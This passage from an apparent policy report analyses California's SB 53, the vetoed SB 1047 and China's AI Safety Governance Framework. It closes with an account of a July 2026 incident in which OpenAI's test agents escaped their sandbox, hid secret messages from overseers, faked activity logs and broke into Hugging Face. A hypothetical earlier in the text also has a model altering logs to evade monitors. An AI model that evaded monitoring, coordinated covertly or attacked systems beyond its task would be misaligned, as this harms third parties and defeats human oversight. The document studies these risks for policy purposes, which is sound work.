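The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across separate incidents. If a model helped fraudsters take $2 million from each of 1,000 firms in unconnected frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit. The second item on the list would probably also exclude an attack on a power grid in which a gang directed a model step by step, because humans would be supervising the attack.

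The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, a fall in the value of shares, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Another exception covers information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exception reflects advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert group wrote for the governor. The report recommended concentrating on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

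### The published framework and the release report

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards on the basis of those tests;
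- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company so that employees carry all this out;
- managing risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

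The list of required subjects is demanding, but the developer decides what to write about each one. A company that truthfully stated it uses no outside assessors would have described its approach to the fifth subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, says the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, without prescribing any standard. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", but the final version requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" testing.

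The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer only has to give its website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can put this information in the system card, the technical document that most of them already publish with a model.

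A developer may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. San Francisco Public Press pointed out that SB 53 gives no official a right to read the unredacted text on request. The Attorney General may still be able to subpoena it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that something is wrong.

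### What developers must tell the state in private

The transparency report covers only released models, but a company may use a powerful model internally for some time before releasing it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", the developer's own framework determines how often and how thoroughly it assesses these risks, and a company that seldom assesses its internal models has little to report.

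The Office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. The statute recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

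The first three require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody got hurt. Legislators added this condition for theft on 5 September; the July 2025 draft did not include it, according to San Francisco Public Press. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the paper that theft matters in itself because a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report the same theft, even if nobody is hurt.

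Only the fourth kind of incident can give the state an early warning, and it has several conditions. Suppose a model doing routine programming inside a company alters the activity logs so that its monitors will not notice it has copied a password. The model has deceived its developer, and nobody was testing it for deception. The developer must still judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. If the developer decides that it does not, it files no report, and officials have no occasion to disagree. The threshold is high in practice too. In August 2026 an official from the Office told legislators that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face a month earlier "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

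A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the Act does not define "discover". If an automated monitor flags an incident on 1 March but no engineer understands it until 20 March, the report could be due on 16 March or 4 April. When the guide appeared in early 2026, the Office had not yet released its official reporting system and was meanwhile listing contact details on its website.

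The public does not see incident reports or internal-use summaries, which are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 it must also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

### Whistleblowers

The state has no inspectors inside these companies, so it depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example,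 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on its investigation, and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes an engineer on another team who notices a problem, and late amendments removed contractors as well. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, considered the protection largely illusory because of these changes. That somewhat overstates the gap, because an older section of the Labor Code still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, including SB 53. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that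 breaks no rule has no such protection, and this could happen quite often because SB 53 sets few rules about danger.

### The duty to obey one's own framework

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it has published, and a developer that fails to do so can be liable for a penalty. The Act therefore imposes a process duty in addition to requiring disclosure and giving some protection to whistleblowers. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, presented it as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law.

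The clause requires a developer to follow its own framework. Suppose a company's framework allows only 40 named employees, each with a hardware key, to copy a model's weights, but investigators find that 200 employees could copy them. The company has violated SB 53 even if nobody stole anything, and it can't defend itself by arguing that its security was better than its competitors'.

Company B's framework, by contrast, states that it "restricts access to weights according to business need", and 200 of its employees can copy them too. The Attorney General would find it very hard to prove that company B broke such a vague promise. Both companies have the same security, but only company A, whose framework is more specific, is at risk of enforcement. A company lawyer who reads company A's draft therefore has good reason to suggest company B's wording, as Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict.

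Developers still have some reasons to write a specific framework. Customers, journalists and competitors can read a vague one and criticise it. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also write measurable risk tiers for the AI Office. If one of them publishes the same document in California, the state's Attorney General can hold it to those tiers. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to use the same document, so a cautious one could publish a less detailed version in California.

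A developer may also change the commitments in its framework, but within 30 days of a material modification it must publish the new framework and a justification. The Act doesn't define a good justification, and nobody has to approve it. A company could lawfully justify dropping a precaution by writing that its competitors don't take it, provided that was true.

Because the Act gives a developer 30 days to publish a modified framework, it is unclear which version binds the developer in the meantime. For example, a company's framework might require outside testing before the release of any model above a certain cyber score. The company deletes this requirement on 1 June, releases such a model without the testing on 4 June, and publishes the new framework on 30 June. The Attorney General could argue that the Act binds a developer to its published framework, which on 4 June was still the old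 one. The company would answer that the Act lets it modify first and publish afterwards. The company's reading seems to fit the wording about modifications better, but it would greatly weaken the duty to comply, and California courts are meant to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes.

A large developer that skips a promised test violates the duty to comply, and if it then announces that it followed its framework, it also violates the rule on truthful statements. That rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a model is safe but has not looked at the test results might therefore still be liable.

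### Fines, and no power to stop a release

The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer on four grounds: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignores its framework for a month has committed a single violation or one for each day.

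Causing harm is not one of the four grounds for a fine under SB 53. A developer whose model killed 50 people would owe nothing under the statute if it had published its documents, told the truth, reported the disaster on time and followed its framework. The victims could still sue under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. A developer that fails in one of these duties can be fined even if nobody has been harmed. San Francisco Public Press therefore misread the statute when it divided $1 million by 50 victims and arrived at a fine of $20,000 per life.

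SB 53 gives California no power to delay a release, restrict a model or recall it. The European Commission has such powers under Article 93, subject to conditions. To get a court order against a developer's practices, California has to rely on other law, as it did in November 2026 when it sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state asked for injunctions and $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

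Violations may be harder to discover than to punish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft would have filled part of this gap by requiring each large developer, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it had substantially followed its own protocol. The auditor would have sent a summary to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns.

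### SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill by the same senator. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against intruders, build in the ability to shut it down completely and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable such harm and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

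In substance this was a duty of reasonable care, the standard that American courts apply in negligence cases, and it would have been a risk-mitigation duty. Company B could not have defended its loose security by pointing to its loose framework, because a court would have compared its conduct with that of a careful developer. SB 53 keeps this idea only in its findings, where the Legislature declared that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". No section of the Act requires that care or penalizes its absence.

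SB 1047 would also have imposed more oversight and higher penalties than SB 53. According to LegiPlex, a legislative database, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026 and give the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine could have been $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction.

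Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill, calling the risks it was meant to address hypothetical. He vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

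The first objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same compute threshold. But SB 53 requires less of the companies above the threshold, so a misplaced threshold burdens them less. This suggests that the burden of the duties mattered more to him than the bill's scope, although the veto message emphasized scope more.

Some of SB 1047's supporters now argue that the veto was a serious mistake. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local in September 2026 that the state could by then have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued for federal regulation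 instead. Nobody can test these claims, but the bill's effect on developers by the summer of 2026 might have been modest, because the audits would have started only that year, under standards that a new board had yet to write.

### The case for gathering evidence first

SB 53's defenders start from what they call the evidence dilemma. Safeguards imposed while evidence about AI risks is thin may prove useless or unnecessary, but if a legislature waits for strong evidence, the harm may come first, perhaps after a sudden jump in capabilities. A disclosure law lets the legislature act without choosing safeguards yet, by making developers reveal what they know so that later laws can build on it. Woodside calls this "evidence-generating policy."

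After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, based its principles for this approach on the motto "trust but verify". The report compared AI with tobacco, whose manufacturers knew from their own research that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else does, so a law that makes them disclose their test results could help governments regulate long before the damage is obvious.

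*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study with Scott Singer as lead writer, extended the argument to the Act's first year. It described SB 53 as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It also said California would need to go beyond the Act, with a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. The study's writers were not all outsiders. Cuéllar, who had led the 2025 expert group, helped write it and has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

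Disclosure is easier to justify as a way to build trust than as a way to verify developers' claims. The Act does not require independent audits, although they were one of the expert group's main recommendations, according to San Francisco Public Press. The state must rely instead on a right to receive summaries, a ban on misleading statements and protection for some employees. These let it check a company's claims against each other more easily than against the facts.

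The incident rules pose a second difficulty for this argument, because SB 53 excludes most near misses. An evidence-gathering law should collect information about near misses, since they are far more common than disasters and happen earlier. Aviation regulators, for example, learn from planes that almost collide. Under SB 53, the harm that earlier evidence might have helped prevent has often already happened by the time a report is due.

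Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* was harsher, concluding that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It scored the Act against ten principles on a four-level scale. It rated the Act partial on security, transparency and cooperation, and vague on safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design. The Act scored zero on data stewardship and explainability.

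Not all of those low scores matter here. The Act got zero for data stewardship partly because it doesn't cover intellectual property in training data, which has little to do with mass casualties. The phrase about intentions also leaves out two provisions: a large developer must disclose the results of its assessments as well as its plans, and it may have to pay a penalty if it departs from those plans. But the analysis is right that SB 53 neither prohibits dangerous releases nor requires independent audits. A reader who accepts the evidence dilemma could see the missing prohibition as a deliberate delay. The missing audits are harder to defend on that ground, since an audit produces evidence and leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

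Newsom said that the Act "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Enforcement and amendment up to December 2026

In February 2026 Wiener thought it too soon to judge the Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). At a hearing in August, seven months after the Act took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark shows that a legislator well placed to know could not tell whether the Act was working, though it is not evidence of widespread breaches. She also said that when the bill passed, no frontier company's models had reached the level of danger that would require an incident report.

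As of early December 2026, no penalties under SB 53 or amendments to it were publicly known. The Legislature had passed separate laws, including SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification from 1 January 2027. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked in August for SB 53 to be strengthened. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for developers, require independent testing and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, described them as proposals for legislation, so they are not yet binding.

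President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to report under the federal rule and then broke it would also violate SB 53.

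The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General should publish the first official figures in 2027, when they begin their annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers. The figures may be hard to interpret. For example, if the Office reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, legislators will not be able to tell whether the models operated safely, developers failed to report incidents, or the incidents fell below the reporting threshold.

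## China: the advisory measures of AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends particular safeguards that developers can use to reduce catastrophic risk, but it has no legal force, and developers face no penalty for ignoring them. California's SB 53, by contrast, binds large developers to a plan that they largely write themselves.

### Who wrote it and what kind of document it is

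The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the drafting of Framework 2.0. According to the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write it. The framework came out on 15 September 2025 as a technical document of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

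Sheehan and Singer compared the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both documents are guidance that standards bodies and regulators can later build on, but Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

Sheehan and Singer asked whether the framework was meant mainly for foreigners, in which case it would reveal little about what Beijing expects of its own developers. An official English translation accompanied the Chinese text, and the framework refers to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But China released it at its annual cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where it presented a different AI initiative. The previous version had also led to domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was aimed mainly at a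 domestic audience, which seems right.

### What changed from version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sorted risks into two groups, those inherent in the technology and those arising from its applications. Version 2.0 added a third group for wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and energy use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also introduced a scale for grading risks. Its safety guidelines are organized by the stages of a system's life, whereas version 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies deploying a model should check outside tools for vulnerabilities.

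Geopolitechs described version 1.0 (2024) as a declaration and version 2.0 as an instruction manual. That is fair for the guidelines as a whole, but less so for catastrophic risk, because version 1.0 already contained some of the main advice on it.

### Weapons of mass destruction

Framework 2.0 warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It recommends that developers exclude sensitive data in these fields from training data. A model trained without the protocol for growing a pathogen will be less able to explain it, even to a user who gets past the model's refusals. Version 1.0 gave the same advice in almost the same words.

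The advice leaves two problems open. First, version 1.0 did not define sensitive data, and much of biology is useful both for vaccine research and for making weapons. Second, filtering the training data does not stop a model from looking up this knowledge in documents while it answers. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework itself warns that terrorists could obtain the knowledge this way, through "retrieval-augmented generation".

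Version 1.0 also advised developers and providers to remove functions that people might abuse, and to improve their ability to trace what customers use a system for, so as to prevent its use in making such weapons. A company can trace how customers use a chatbot that runs on its own servers, because it sees the requests.

### Loss of control

TC260's 2024 framework already listed the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It classed this as an "ethical risk", alongside discrimination. The measures for ethical risks were to filter data and check outputs for discrimination, and to give AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors effective emergency controls. The framework therefore offered very little to prevent or counter the AI takeover it described.

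Version 2.0 goes further, with an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control and recommends a control system at critical stages so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These would presumably stop a system automatically when its behaviour crosses a limit, or let an operator stop it by hand. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a Chinese-language explainer of the framework, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

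An emergency stop is a sensible precaution, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a model is doing something wrong. It also works only on computers the operator controls, so it will not stop a copy that the model has already made of itself on another company's servers.

### Open models

The same limitation is more serious for models whose weights anyone can download. *Red Lines* (2026), a US report that treats Chinese AI as a national-security threat, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models of this kind. Once such a model is on someone else's computer, its developer can't trace its use, switch off a function or trigger a circuit breaker.

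Sheehan and Singer called Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks. The framework describes how a flaw in one open model can spread to every product built on it, and warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It responds by calling for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. As Sheehan and Singer observed, this is unsatisfying. The measure addresses accidental flaws but does not cover what a developer should do if it finds that its model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, such as keeping the weights private or releasing them only after removing the dangerous knowledge. The framework is therefore least specific about open release, which many leading Chinese developers have chosen.

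### Grading risks and testing models

Framework 2.0 grades risk on five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sector regulators, such as those for health or energy, are supposed to adapt the scale to their own field.

If a hospital used a model to write appointment letters and an electricity company used the same model to operate substations, the hospital's system might be graded low risk and the electricity company's major. That distinction is useful to a regulator of hospitals or power grids. The grading works less well for a powerful new model that its developer has not released, because the model has no application yet and only a few users inside the company. Two of the three factors would lower its grade, however dangerous its capabilities were. The EU and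 California avoid this problem by using training compute, which doesn't depend on how anyone uses the model.

Version 1.0 of the framework was closer to the approach of the EU and California. It recommended that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, which it did not quantify, and require safety protection for them from design to maintenance.

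Framework 2.0 also calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". A grade is of little use if nobody can measure what a model can do. Sheehan and Singer found that a growing number of Chinese organisations test models, but judged that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. One of the main testers is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it invites companies to register for its assessments, so they can choose not to take part. Officials may be unable to replace these tests with their own. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described a shortage of specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models among the responsible authorities, with parallel problems in the United States and China.

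### Specific advice, and binding rules on other subjects

Much of this advice resembles a risk-mitigation duty, since removing weapons data and installing an emergency stop would change the model or the way it runs. Some of it is more specific than Article 55, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but names no safeguards. However, no law compels developers to follow Framework 2.0, whereas under Article 55 a provider can be fined for leaving a risk in place.

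Legislators who write a binding rule have to expect that companies will challenge it and that it will still apply in several years. A committee writing guidance does not have to plan for either. If a recommended safeguard turns out to be useless, the committee can drop it from the next version, and TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024.

Developers in China do face binding rules, but mainly on other subjects. Sheehan and Singer identified control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for these rules, with data privacy, discrimination and effects on workers playing a smaller part. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. In 2026 the government added rules for AI companions, which completely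 ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. (Concordia AI is a research and consulting group on AI safety with offices in Beijing and Singapore.)

These rules can require a great deal of a company that runs a chatbot, but they would apply much less to a model that escaped from its test environment before release, or to one that helped a single chemist in private.

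### What Chinese developers have done

Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published in December 2024. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported that CAICT presented an expanded version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and others. It added commitments on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, and CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. The host was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries.

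AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called the expansion slight and noted that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was missing from the second round. None of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework, had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. METR's December 2025 survey counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework, none of them Chinese.

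The main exception is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models. The two organisations also published results from frontier-risk tests that built on international practice, according to AI Frontiers. This shows that a Chinese institution can publish such material without getting into trouble with the authorities, but it isn't evidence that commercial developers follow the process. They are under more pressure than Shanghai AI Lab to release a model before a competitor does.

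The known steps by companies in 2026 are narrower. Thirteen companies had signed a separate set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter's headlines from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyber offence in Kimi, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing its task.

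Some of these steps may reduce risk more than a published framework would. A staged release, for example, gives a company time to notice a problem before everyone has the model. But outsiders cannot learn from any of them how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to refuse to release it. As of early December, there was also no widely known full safety framework or set of dangerous-capability results from a leading Chinese company for its 2026 models.

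Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he wrote that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. His contacts close to the regulators used "safety" to mean security and control of information, and paid comparatively little attention to weapons misuse.

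Several developers told Graylin that American restrictions on chip exports make the problem worse, because a company short of computing power is more likely to cut back on testing. This may be partly true, but companies that want the chips also have an interest in saying it. Graylin's account rests on conversations at one conference, so it is better evidence of how these companies talk about safety than of what their engineers do.

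### From recommendations to standards

Some of the framework's advice may become compulsory. China has both mandatory and voluntary national standards. In September 2026 Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, drawing on Reuters, reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first such standard. If it requires agents to have an emergency stop, that recommendation in Framework 2.0 will become a duty.

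In a May 2026 policy on AI agents, three authorities, including the CAC, named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and "calls on" them to protect against data poisoning and other attacks. A requirement to improve is hard to enforce because a company can nearly always point to some improvement.

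Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classifying and grading AI applications. In January 2026 its secretariat circulated a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications, whose drafters include CNCERT/CC, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi. Practice guides explain standards and are not compulsory.

TC260 published Framework 3.0, the current version, on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that it keeps the logic of its predecessors but updates the risks and countermeasures. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. A new appendix covers agents. According to the South Korean site OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, each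 agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human should approve its high-risk actions, and the operator should withdraw its credentials when it retires the agent. These measures are much more practical than a general recommendation of human control, but they are still only advice. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) paraphrases a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying that the framework "sets out recommendations".

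| Document | Stage by late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for classifying and grading AI applications | TC260 sought drafters from September 2025 | No, not yet in force |
| Practice guide on the security of AI applications | Draft of January 2026 | No |
| Policy on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Unclear how far |
| Standard on the identity of agents (GB/Z 185-2026) | Published | No, the label GB/Z marks guidance |
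| National standard on the safety of agents | In drafting | Yes, once in force |
| Framework 3.0 | Published in September 2026 | No |

### Do developers heed the guidance?

There is a reasonable case that the advisory measures already influence developers as binding duties would, or soon will. The CAC, which guided the framework, also enforces binding rules against companies that offer AI to the public. A company that needs the agency's goodwill for its chatbot may hesitate to disregard its advice on weapons data. Large companies also helped to write these documents, so they know what may become compulsory and can prepare for it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the penalty *P2* for not following through is formally zero. But a Chinese developer may still expect to be penalized later or in some other way, and would then behave as if *P2* were positive.

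A recommendation in version 1.0 of the framework set a precedent by becoming a working rule in about a year. In September 2024, version 1.0 recommended standards for labelling AI-generated content, including visible labels and labels hidden in the file. TC260 released a draft plan for the necessary standards four months later, and some of the labelling standards were in effect by October 2025.

But labelling helps the state to control information, which was already its priority. The advice to exclude weapons data is just as old. TC260 repeated it in 2025, but neither that advice nor the proposal to register the most capable systems is known to have become a binding standard. The labelling precedent therefore shows that Chinese guidance can become binding quickly when it serves a purpose the authorities care about, and reducing catastrophic risk has only recently seemed to be such a purpose.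 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that around the end of 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

Official attention seems to have grown since then. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The planned standard on agents is consistent with that concern, so Framework 2.0 looks like a fairly good guide to future rules on agents. There is less sign that its measures on biological and chemical weapons will become rules, and hardly any sign that those on the release of open models will. China introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI's headline described them as "not the end of open weight".

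It is much harder to establish whether the guidance has already changed what developers do. Graylin's remark that companies treat safety as compliance can support either view, because companies that do only what the law requires will do little about a voluntary framework but would probably obey a mandatory standard. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most had insufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. This is evidence against the view that developers were already following the advice, although Framework 2.0 was only a few months old and some of the models may well have predated it.

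Open weights let researchers test whether Chinese developers followed the framework's advice on training data. Researchers can download a Chinese model from before September 2024 and its successors, remove the refusals from each, and measure how well each answers questions about making weapons. If developers followed the advice, the newer models should do worse on those questions than their general ability would predict. A shortfall would not prove that the framework was the cause, since developers may have filtered the data to satisfy foreign customers. But if there were no shortfall, it would be hard to argue that they had followed the advice.

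## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the laws that applied to it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was subject to both SB 53 and Article 55 at the time. China's Framework 2.0 did not apply to OpenAI because the framework is voluntary guidance written mainly for a Chinese audience.

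### The attack and its disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Even a skilled model scores badly on such a test if it refuses to attack, so the company deliberately switched off some of the safety filters, as Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explained. To contain the agents, it relied on a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be isolated from the outside world. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model.

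The agents reached the internet and, over a weekend, spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI concluded that the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" because they had inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to the test. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents had come across a message board where they left each other secret messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The summary also said that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

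Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to some of the credentials its services use, and had informed the police. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The company said it had neither ordered nor foreseen the attack and had learned of it only after Hugging Face raised the alarm.

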